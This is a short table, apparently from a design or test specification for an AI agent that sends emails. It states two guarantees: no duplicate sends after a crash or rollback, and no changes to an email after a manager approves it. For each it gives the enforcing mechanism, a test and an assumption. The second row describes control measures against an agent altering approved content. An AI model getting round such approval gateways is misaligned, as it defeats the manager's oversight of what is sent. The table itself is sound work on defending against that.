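| A crash or rollback cannot make the agent send the same approved email twice. | A unique identifier and recorded result for each email, stored outside the recovery boundary | Interrupt the harness before and after the mail call, then restore an earlier checkpoint | The mail service recognises repeated identifiers |
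| The agent cannot change an email after a manager approves it. | The gateway keeps the approved recipient, text and attachment and sends that copy | Change each part after approval and check what the gateway sends | The manager read and understood the email |
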